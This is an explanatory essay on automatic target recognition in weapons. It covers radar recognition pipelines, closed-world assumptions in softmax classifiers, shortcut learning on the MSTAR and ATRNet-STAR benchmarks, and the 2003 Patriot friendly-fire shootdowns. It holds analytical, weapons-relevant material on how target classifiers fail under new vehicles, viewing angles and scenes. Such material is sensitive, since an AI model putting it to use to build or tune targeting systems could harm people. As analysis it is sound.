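# Automatic target recognition and the closed-world assumption

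## How target recognition works and where it assumes a closed world

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target types. The data may come from a thermal camera, television camera, laser scanner or radar. Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving platform, day or night and through cloud. ATR dates from the 1970s. Armed forces want it because modern sensors collect more imagery than analysts can look at, and because some threats arrive faster than a person can react.

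*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies 154 military systems that automate some part of targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advises an operator, who decides whether to fire. Another 49 can engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles.

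An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if a supervisor can call off the attack. Human Rights Watch, whose typology Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, describes a human as "in the loop" if they must order each use of force, "on the loop" if they can only call off an attack, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither.

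Every ATR system, advisory or autonomous, uses a target library, which is the fixed set of target types it can identify. These types are stored as signatures or learned from training images. A signature is the pattern an object produces in a given sensor, such as its radar return, heat or outline.

### The recognition chain

Targets are sparse and sensor data are plentiful, so designers arrange recognition as a pipeline. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes how simple algorithms run over all the data and pick out small portions, and more computationally demanding algorithms then examine only those portions. A well-documented example is SAIP (Semi-Automated IMINT Processing; IMINT is image intelligence), a radar system that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored in the 1990s. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System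 in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports that seven image analysts and a supervisor normally needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, while two analysts and a supervisor using SAIP could produce one within five.

The chain begins with detection. SAIP's detector looks for spots that stand out from their surroundings in radar brightness and cuts a small image, called a chip, around each one. Someone has to set the threshold for how much a spot must stand out, and that choice trades false alarms against missed targets. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none, whether the object is a boulder, a bus or a friendly vehicle mistaken for a hostile one. A missed target is a real target the system fails to report. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Novak, Owirka and Netishen, in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric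 SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, worked with 339 targets and five square kilometres of background. They had to set the threshold low to catch most of the targets, and left it to the later stages to remove the many false alarms that resulted. Those stages can only discard detections. As *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) notes, the quality of the detector directly affects everything after it, and a tank the detector misses never reaches the classifier.

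Next the system discards clutter, meaning real objects in the image that are not targets. SAIP measures each candidate's length, width and diameter, and also uses evidence about the terrain and about whether the object was there on an earlier pass. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, 1993) describes an ideal division of labour in which this stage removes trees, rocks and other natural clutter and passes on everything man-made. Farm machinery, civilian lorries and sheds therefore reach the classifier along with the tanks, and the classifier has to reject them.

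Classification assigns a type to the vehicle in a chip. SAIP's library held ten types of military vehicle, each stored as 72 templates, one for every five degrees of viewing angle. The software compares the chip with each template by computing the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. For each type, it takes the lowest error over all angles and converts it into a confidence, the estimated probability that the chip shows that type. An analyst then sees the chip, the proposed name and the best-matching templates side by side.

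SAIP ends by giving its output to a person. A weapon also needs an engagement rule that determines what happens after the classifier gives its answer. The British Brimstone missile searches an area its operator has assigned, accepts armoured vehicles and rejects anything that does not match the assigned signature. When several targets qualify, such weapons rank them by preset criteria like time to impact. The rule also determines the operator's role. Most air defence systems have one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only abort.

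A person who makes the final decision can still misidentify a target. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft and shot it down.

### Stored signatures, rules and learned classifiers

SAIP stores signatures as templates. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile instead carries silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models that operators make from photographs of ships, and its infrared seeker compares what lies ahead with them. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, searches for radio signals from air defence radars and dives onto the source. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a signature in all these cases either matches a stored template or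 does not, and the weapon cannot learn new signatures after launch.

Other systems store no picture of any target. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles at short range, treats an object as a target if its radar track shows that it is coming closer, its predicted path will hit the ship, and its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. Unlike a list of ship silhouettes, these tests don't limit attacks to certain kinds of object, so anything that moves this way can count as a target. Operators therefore enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into such systems to keep engagement zones clear of them.

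Other classifiers learn from images. Engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled examples and adjust its parameters until its output matches the labels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces how radar recognition research moved from physical models of scattering, to features designed by experts, to features that networks learn directly from images. The last approach became dominant in the 2010s. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that machine learning in weapon ATR was still confined to experiments, but that is no longer true.

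Learned recognizers make better use of subtle differences between types, but they are harder to inspect. An engineer can read through a template collection or an emitter list and notice that a vehicle is missing. A trained network's list of names is just as easy to read, but nobody can tell from its parameters which images will trigger which name. Dudgeon and Lacoss noted early that performance on new data depends on how representative the training data are. They also remarked that in some sense every ATR algorithm is model-based, because every one makes prior assumptions about targets and clutter. In a learned recognizer, those assumptions are in the choice of training images.

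### Reiter's assumption and the target library

The most consequential of these assumptions gets its name from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published in 1978), Reiter asked how a computer should treat facts that a database does not contain. In one of his examples, a table records which students four teachers, a, b, c and d, teach, and it lists only a and b as teaching student B. In ordinary logic, a search for teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, because a missing entry proves nothing about c and d. Most people would answer c and d. The closed-world assumption, under which "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false", allows that answer.

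The closed-world assumption saves a lot of space, since the negative facts about any domain far outnumber the positive ones. Reiter made clear that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, so someone unsure whether teacher a teaches student C could not use it. He thought most applications met this condition, and his main example, an airline timetable, clearly does. If the database shows no Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is none, because the airline decides which flights exist. An army, by contrast, does not decide which vehicles its opponent will bring to the battlefield or which ones local residents will be driving there.

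In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) distinguishes the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. An ATR system can make either assumption, and the resulting errors differ.

A recogniser that must give every image chip a name from its library assumes domain closure, applied to types rather than individuals, meaning that every object is one of the listed types. It gives an unlisted tractor a listed name, which produces a false alarm. A missile that attacks only on a match and treats everything else as no target makes the closed-world assumption in Reiter's original sense, because it treats failure to match as proof of absence. It therefore misses an enemy vehicle that is not in the library.

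The same inference can also lead a system to mistake friends for enemies. Many air defence systems send a coded query to an aircraft and wait for the right reply, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). In practice, IFF can confirm only friends. A rule that counted every silent aircraft as hostile would apply the closed-world assumption to the list of friends, and its errors would be false alarms.

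Reiter also proved that the closed-world assumption can lead to a contradiction. If a database records only that at least one of a and b has some property, it does not prove that a has it or that b has it, so closed-world reasoning treats both claims as false, which contradicts the record. A loosely similar problem can arise in target recognition when an object is certainly either a tank or a personnel carrier but the evidence is split evenly between them. The object may fall short of the required match for each type, and a system that tests the types separately will then discard it as neither.

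For learned classifiers, the closed-world assumption can be stated mathematically. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, uses D_K for samples of the known classes and D_U for samples of classes that never appear in training. Training data come only from D_K, but signals encountered in use may come from either set. A closed-world classifier is designed as if D_U were empty.

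### A worked example

Suppose a library lists three types: tank, armoured personnel carrier and howitzer. For a given radar image the network produces a raw score for each, here 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The usual last step turns these into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

share of type i = e^(score i) ÷ (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3))

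The three powers are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, and they add up to 10.14. Dividing each by this total gives 73% for the tank, 16% for the personnel carrier and 11% for the howitzer. The shares sum to 100% because the formula divides by the total, which includes only the targets in the library. If the object was in fact a combine harvester, the output is still "tank, 73%", because the formula gives no share to anything outside the library.

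Softmax also discards information that might have cast doubt on the result, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Had the network returned −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9, the shares would have been the same, even if scores that low meant that the image resembled none of the three types. With three types, the winning share can never fall below a third, however strange the object.

Adding a type to the library can change the result even when the image stays the same. If a fourth type, "lorry", is added and scores 3.0, it gets 66% and the tank falls from 73% to 24%, though the tank's own score is still 2.0. The 73% was the tank's share among three candidates, and it could be read as the probability that the object was a tank only if the object had to be one of those three.

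*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of such mismatches between training and use, points out that traditional classifiers must place every input in one of the trained classes. Researchers have commonly tried to fix this by requiring a minimum confidence, assuming that unknown objects will score low. But the harvester at 73% would clear a minimum of 70%. Open-set recognition, which identifies known types and labels everything else "unknown", needs a better test than a minimum confidence.

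### Four kinds of novelty

Novelty is any object, configuration, condition or activity that was not represented when the system was built. Radar researchers call part of this "extended operating conditions", which Zhou and colleagues group into changes in the target, the environment and the sensor. Two other kinds of novelty matter for weapons. An object may be of a type missing from the library, or a listed object may have a new use but the same signature.

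Novak and colleagues built the SAIP library from ten vehicles and tested the classifier, which could answer "unknown", on eight others. Two of these, the HMMWV light utility vehicle and the M35 lorry, belonged to no listed type. With radar images that resolved details of 0.3 metres, the classifier answered "unknown" for 438 of the 499 images of these two vehicles. It assigned a listed type to the other 61, and in 37 of those it mistook a HMMWV for an M113 armoured personnel carrier. Such a mistake is a false alarm if the vehicle is civilian or friendly. New types tend to cause false alarms wherever a system must pick a listed type or does so easily. Where a system rejects unlisted types well, a new enemy vehicle becomes a missed target instead. Extending the library helps only with the types someone thinks to add. *An efficient multi-target SAR ATR algorithm* (1998) reports that the enhanced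 SAIP had to recognise 20 types instead of 10, which is still a closed list.

When a known type appears in a new configuration, the errors are mostly missed targets. The same test included a T-72 tank with fuel drums on its rear, although the T-72 in the library had none. The classifier labeled 39 of its 255 images "unknown", compared with 4 of 251 for a T-72 without its side skirts. Nobody could have predicted that drums would matter about ten times as much as skirts. In SAIP, an "unknown" tank still goes to an analyst, who may well recognize it, but a missile that fires only on a match would not attack it.

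New sensing conditions cause both missed targets and false detections. Dudgeon and Lacoss note that a tank can appear hotter or colder than its background in a thermal image, so a detector tuned to hot spots can miss a tank that has stood all night with its engine off. Camouflage and partial cover also hide targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review that found significantly more false detections in worse weather or against more cluttered backgrounds.

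In SAR, even a small change in the radar's viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Recognition also depends on resolution. When Novak and colleagues coarsened the images from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, correct classification fell from 93.9% to 45.4%, and 302 of the 499 images of vehicles outside the library were labelled as library vehicles. They had rebuilt the templates for each resolution, so the drop came only from the loss of information in the images. Using a library built from sharp images on blurred ones would add a mismatch between the two.

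New activity or use is the hardest to detect with a sensor, because the object may match its signature perfectly. Robotic sentry guns can tell that a target is human but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not detect civilians around a target. Nor could they judge whether a person had surrendered, except for a South Korean sentry robot that could detect raised arms. A test of the classifier would therefore count a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender as a correct recognition, although firing on it would be an attack on people whom the law protects. For deciding whom to attack, that recognition is a false alarm, and naming vehicles more accurately would not remove it. A civilian pickup truck that carries a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin produces the opposite error, because the recogniser correctly names it as a pickup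 and the system misses a real target.

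## What a high score on the MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR vehicle tests measures

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of radar images of vehicles that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s. It was the first public dataset for classifying targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, and more than half of studies on automatic target recognition in SAR images still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Neural networks now score about 99% on its standard test.

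The MSTAR set holds 14,557 chips of ten vehicle types. Eight are fighting vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and the other two are a lorry and a bulldozer. Each vehicle stands in the centre of its chip on open grass, and the radar imaged it from all sides. Most of the public images come from a single location, with the radar looking down at 15° or 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle).

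In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 chips taken at 17° and then classifies 3,203 chips taken at 15°. It has to give each chip one of ten vehicle names, and every chip shows one of those ten vehicles. The score is therefore the share of chips it classifies correctly when every vehicle is on the list, centred in the frame and seen under almost the same conditions as in training. In Reiter's terms, the test assumes domain closure and uses only images that satisfy that assumption.

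### Extended operating conditions and confuser vehicles

The engineers behind MSTAR knew that a recogniser needs harder tests than this. Ross and Mossing (1999), describing how the programme designed and interpreted its evaluations, stressed that evaluation should be independent and should assess extensibility, roughly how well a recogniser copes with conditions beyond those in its training data. Zhou and colleagues' list of these extended operating conditions includes articulation (such as a turned turret), changes in configuration or material, camouflage, partial cover, and new viewing angles or resolutions.

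Researchers can run only some of these tests with the public images. Several of the ten types have no public images at the steeper depression angles of 30° and 45°, so a test at those angles can't cover the whole list. Where images are missing, researchers alter the ones they have. Liu and colleagues are sceptical of this. For example, researchers usually imitate a partly hidden vehicle by filling part of the chip with zeros, but a real building can cast a radar shadow that dims the vehicle, and a tree beside the vehicle adds its own echoes.

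All of these tests still use vehicles from the library. To see how a classifier handles other vehicles, engineers used confusers, which are vehicles deliberately left out of the library but included in the test, such as the HMMWV and the M35 lorry in the SAIP test. Such a test measures both accuracy and the share of confusers that the classifier gives a listed name. Setting how strict a match the classifier requires involves the same kind of trade-off as setting the detector's threshold, so engineers plot the two rates against each other across all settings and choose a point on the curve.

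Accuracy alone does not measure whether a network can reject vehicles of types it was not trained on, known as confusers. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 chips and no confusers, and a network with ten possible answers could not reject one anyway. The seven test settings that Liu and colleagues built for the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset also contain no vehicle types absent from training. Open-set researchers have revived testing with confusers on the MSTAR images by training on some vehicle types and treating the others as unknown.

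### The ground around the vehicle

Even for listed vehicles, the 99% may not measure recognition of the vehicle. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several ATR methods reached high MSTAR scores by exploiting background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. If the same grass surrounds the T-72 in both sets, the grass alone is enough to identify it. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, similarly complained that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden.

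Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, whether or not that is the object itself. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, measures the size of this shortcut in ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image classifier pre-trained on photographs. Each result is an average over three training runs.

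Shaya trained and tested separate networks on four kinds of input: the whole chip, the background with a square around the vehicle blanked out, the square with everything outside it blanked out, and only the position of the square, with no radar image. The last input tested whether a network could identify the vehicle type from the vehicle's placement in the chip. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a test, so a network could not use its size to identify the type.

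On MSTAR the network scored 99.1% with whole chips. With the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 chip blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, it still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Radar shadow extending beyond the blanked square probably does not explain this score, because blanking only the central 64 by 64 pixels, which would leave far more of any shadow visible, raised it only to 74.9%. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ground. It is hard to establish why the ground differs by vehicle type, because the collection details that might explain it are not public.

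The 73.3% result shows how much the background could contribute, but not how much a network trained on whole chips uses it. Shaya trained a fresh network on the background alone, and the vehicle alone was also nearly sufficient, at 98.5%. Two earlier experiments that Shaya cites come closer to measuring how much such a network uses the background. In 2021, Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the images given to an already trained classifier with 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33%, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle (27%). Some of that fall may have occurred because a chip without its surroundings looks unlike anything in training. Geng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by replacing the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%, so networks trained on MSTAR do rely on the background.

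### New scenes in ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries and special-purpose vehicles. A drone imaged them in a city, a factory and a woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Some vehicles are off-centre in their chips. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct chips.

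The standard ATRNet-STAR test divides the image chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya says he did not re-divide the data himself because chips of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random division puts them in both the training and test sets. The official division has the same problem, so a score on the test partly measures how well a network recognises near-copies of images it was trained on.

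A second test is closer to what a weapon would face. The network trains on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and is tested on identifying vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya ran his controls on both tests. The column for training scenes gives accuracy on sandstone and bare-soil images that he held back from training.

| What the network sees | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
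|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearest ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not run | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Networks still use the background as a shortcut on a larger and more varied dataset. With the vehicle removed, the network classified 63.3% of the chips correctly in the standard test, about 25 times the rate of guessing. In new scenes, it classified only 6.9% correctly from the background alone, and its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when Shaya removed the background. The network had learned to associate certain ground with certain vehicles, so new ground led to errors.

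But removing the background recovered only eight points of a 74-point loss. Networks that saw just the vehicle and the ground closest to it still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. One reason may be that Shaya's control left much of the ground in place. It kept a square 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's bounding box is about 45 by 45, so roughly two thirds of the "vehicle" image is not vehicle. Liu and colleagues show another reason, which is that the same car at the same angle has a visibly different signature in different scenes because nearby buildings shade it and trees overlap it in the image. The 96.8% starting point is also somewhat flattering and not fully independent, since Shaya used the held-back images to decide which version of the network to keep. None of this improves the 22.8%, but it does mean that eliminating the networks' reliance on background would leave most of the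 loss.

The ATRNet-STAR paper had already reported a similar collapse, with ConvNeXt scoring 96.0% on the standard test and 16.5% on new scenes. All ten classification methods in the paper lost more than fifty points, ending between 12.9% and 33.6%. The best of them, HDANet, also learns to outline the vehicle, which fits the idea that separating vehicle from ground helps. Shaya's score on the standard test was lower, at 90.8%, because he limited the training images per type, while his score on new scenes was higher, at 22.8%. The way the network is trained therefore changes the scores by a few points, but the collapse occurs either way.

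Shaya found that SARATR-X, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background more than ConvNeXt, which was pre-trained on photographs, although pre-training on radar images might be expected to have the opposite effect. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt, while the two networks scored about the same on whole chips. On new scenes SARATR-X reached 16.8%, against 19.5% in the published baselines. Shaya suggests that its training method, filling in hidden parts of radar images, may teach it terrain texture particularly well, but he has not tested this.

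Some changes of condition reduce accuracy much less. In the baselines of Liu and colleagues, a ConvNeXt trained on one radar band scored 88.4% on another, and 83.1% when the polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) changed. The severe drops in accuracy came with new scenes and new viewing angles, and an attacker can't choose where enemy vehicles park or which way they point.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to military targets. ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles, and many of its types are cars that resemble one another far more than a tank resembles a lorry. Its accuracy figure also counts all errors equally, so mistaking one small car for another lowers the score as much as mistaking a bus for an armoured personnel carrier would, though only the second error could get someone killed. Liu and colleagues combined their 40 types with MSTAR's ten in one test, and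 ConvNeXt scored 81.6%. But the military and civilian images come from different radars at different resolutions, so a network could separate the two groups by the look of the image alone, which is the same kind of shortcut.

### Gaps in the library

MSTAR's missing angles are typical of real target libraries, which cover most vehicles under most conditions but not all. Shaya's remaining experiments measure how such omissions affect accuracy. He first trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type in ATRNet-STAR, varying only the depression angles the images came from. A network scored between 83% and 89% at the angle it had trained on. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away, and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same 230 images over two or three angles didn't help.

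For their baselines, Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on more than twice as many 15° images as Shaya used, and got 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Shaya's corresponding figures are 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4%. The additional data gained about nine points at the smallest gap and nothing at the largest, so more training images from a different angle are a poor substitute for images from the test angle.

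In those experiments, no type had training images at the test angle. The last experiment covers a more realistic case, in which only some types lack them. Shaya split the 40 types into four groups of ten. For each group, he trained a network in which that group had 230 images at one angle only, while the other 30 types had 115 images at that angle and 115 at a second angle. He then tested the network at the second angle. The ten types had exactly the same training images as in the earlier experiment, and the main difference was that the other 30 now had images at the test angle.

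| Training angle of the missing types, and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 do | Accuracy on those 30 types | Images of missing types given one of the 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

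Filling in the library for 30 of the 40 vehicle types made the recogniser worse at the ten still missing from it. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and for one group of ten it was 2.7%. The recogniser gave 89.5% of the missing types' images the name of one of the 30 types that had images at that angle, compared with 75% if it had guessed evenly among all 40 names. Those 30 names made up about 98% of its wrong answers for missing types. At the smallest gap, where most answers were right, they still made up 84% of the wrong ones.

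This happens because of how the training images were distributed. Those from the second angle were split evenly among the 30 complete types and included none of the other ten. Viewing angle changes a radar image a great deal, and a network that can detect the second angle does best in training by giving the ten missing types a probability near zero whenever it detects that angle. The softmax step then divides the full 100% among the 30 remaining types. A missing vehicle at the new angle may still look somewhat like itself, but the network has learned that images from this angle never show that vehicle. Shaya gives a similar explanation, though he did not test the mechanism directly. This is the closed-world assumption applied to combinations of type and angle, because the network treats a combination it never saw in training as one that doesn't exist.

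Shaya describes the result as a "confident identification" of the wrong vehicle, but his experiment recorded only which name the network ranked first, and he reports no confidence figures. The mechanism gives good reason to expect high confidence in many of these errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught them. The network also had no "unknown" answer available. The result comes only from Shaya's experiment, which used one network, three pairs of angles and civilian vehicles. The baselines of Liu and colleagues include no setting in which some vehicle types have an angle that others lack.

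The danger is that an operator who tested the network only on the 30 complete types at the second angle would think it works reasonably well, because it recognised them with 69% to 86% accuracy.

Shaya proposes a remedy that would not require a better network. A radar operator always knows the angle at which an image was taken, and the owner of a library knows which angles it contains for each vehicle type. Software can therefore compute the gap between the image's angle and the nearest one in the library for each candidate type, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large for any of them. Shaya has not tested this, and how well it works depends on which types count as candidates. Checking only the type the network named would miss nearly all the errors in the experiment, because the wrong name almost always belonged to a type with library images at exactly that angle. Checking a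 shortlist of the network's best guesses has a similar weakness, because training pushes types with no images at that angle down the ranking. The software therefore has to check every type in the library, which in the experiment would mean sending every image taken at the second angle to an analyst, including those the network would have identified correctly.

The rule may be acceptable on an intelligence analyst's workstation, but in a missile with no analyst to ask, it would amount to a ban on engagement at any angle where the library has a serious gap. Setting the limit is also difficult. Shaya had images only in steps of 15°, and accuracy across a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on the angles involved. Depression angle is the easy case, because the sensor's position determines it. The direction a vehicle points matters at least as much. In the baselines of Liu and colleagues,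 a ConvNeXt that had seen vehicles from only a sixth of the compass scored 21.1% on the rest. The software would have to estimate that direction from the image, and Liu and colleagues caution that such estimates can confuse one angle with another. The rule cannot be applied to a vehicle that is not in the library, because there is no gap to compute.

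## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

A recogniser can make the closed-world assumption even if it was never trained on images. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, classifies the objects its radar tracks using criteria that engineers programmed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as missiles, killing three aircrew. Between those two losses, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot radar.

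Patriot's task in that war was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range missiles that fly in a high arc. According to the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the public summary of a classified review by the Pentagon's outside advisers, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions as the Harpy does. A battery could therefore fire at a target its software classified as a missile when it would have had little reason to fire at one classified as an aircraft.

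### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, ZG710 and another Tornado were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. ZG710's crew had completed their checks and noted that the IFF (identification friend or foe) switches were in the right position. They were following the published speeds and heights for the return, and the pilot had just begun to descend.

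A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked up the Tornado. The battery's software compared the aircraft's flight profile with stored criteria, and the descent matched those for an anti-radiation missile. The battery also received no reply to its IFF query, which was another of the criteria. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains, and this icon meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

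The crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The board of inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it.) The two figures may measure different intervals, since a crew can spend much of a minute noticing a new track and querying it. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado 25 kilometres away at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

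Patriot doctrine taught crews to react quickly and engage early. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado matched a missile only briefly, and the crew had to act in that time.

### Criteria for missiles from anywhere in the world

The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board considered that the criteria "should have been much tauter, based on the known ...", and named them as a contributory factor in the loss.

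The Ministry of Defence summary gives no speeds or angles, but invented numbers show how a broad rule causes this kind of error. Suppose an enemy's only anti-radiation missile flies at 700 to 900 metres per second, while a slower one made elsewhere flies at 250 to 400. A rule that covers both might accept any speed from 250 to 900. A jet descending at 260 metres per second would then pass the speed test, although it would fail a test written only for the enemy's missile. Covering more foreign missiles can widen the range but never narrow it, and the added speeds may be ones at which aircraft also fly. An RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's engagement criteria.

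In the SAIP and ATRNet-STAR tests, errors came from vehicles or viewing angles missing from the library. Patriot's list of missiles was longer than the war in Iraq required, and the extra entries made a false alarm more likely. The criteria also made no allowance for an innocent explanation of the same evidence. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, descending towards its base past a Patriot battery, met every condition for a missile. If an object's flight profile matched and it gave no reply, the software classified it as a missile, in effect treating its list of friends as complete. The board concluded that a reply in the encrypted IFF mode would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

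Narrower criteria also carry a risk. If Iraq had secretly bought an unusual anti-radiation missile, a rule based on the known Iraqi threat might have let it through to hit the battery's crew. The designers had reason to prefer a broad rule for a system that might deploy anywhere. The board criticized the failure to adjust that rule for the war in Iraq.

The rules of engagement did not offset this breadth. The board found them "not robust enough" to stop a friendly aircraft from being classed as an anti-radiation missile and then attacked in self-defence. A few weeks into the war, the physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. That is sensible, but a ban on firing at aeroplanes does not protect one that the software has labelled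 a missile.

### Identification equipment and an isolated battery

IFF has several modes, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but the crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the crew's poor communications might have contributed to that. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode 1, and a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

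The board concluded that the IFF on the Tornado, ZG710, had a fault. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also logged no problem. But there was no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit warning might not show. Procedures existed for an aircraft without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew theirs had failed. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries.

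The battery was also cut off from other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had the proper voice and data links. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

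How much a human decision-maker can add depends on the information available to them. An analyst using SAIP saw the radar image itself and could overrule the software. The Patriot crew had an icon and an unanswered query, both already reflected in the classification. They needed other information to doubt the icon, and they had very little.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Within three days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16 on a mission over Iraq, and its pilot fired on the radar. This time, a friendly radar was mistaken for a hostile one. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The pilots had reason to be nervous. Lambeth, an air-power analyst quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, reported that Patriot radars had locked on to more than a few allied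 aircraft, whose crews manoeuvred hard and called for someone to stop the battery.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

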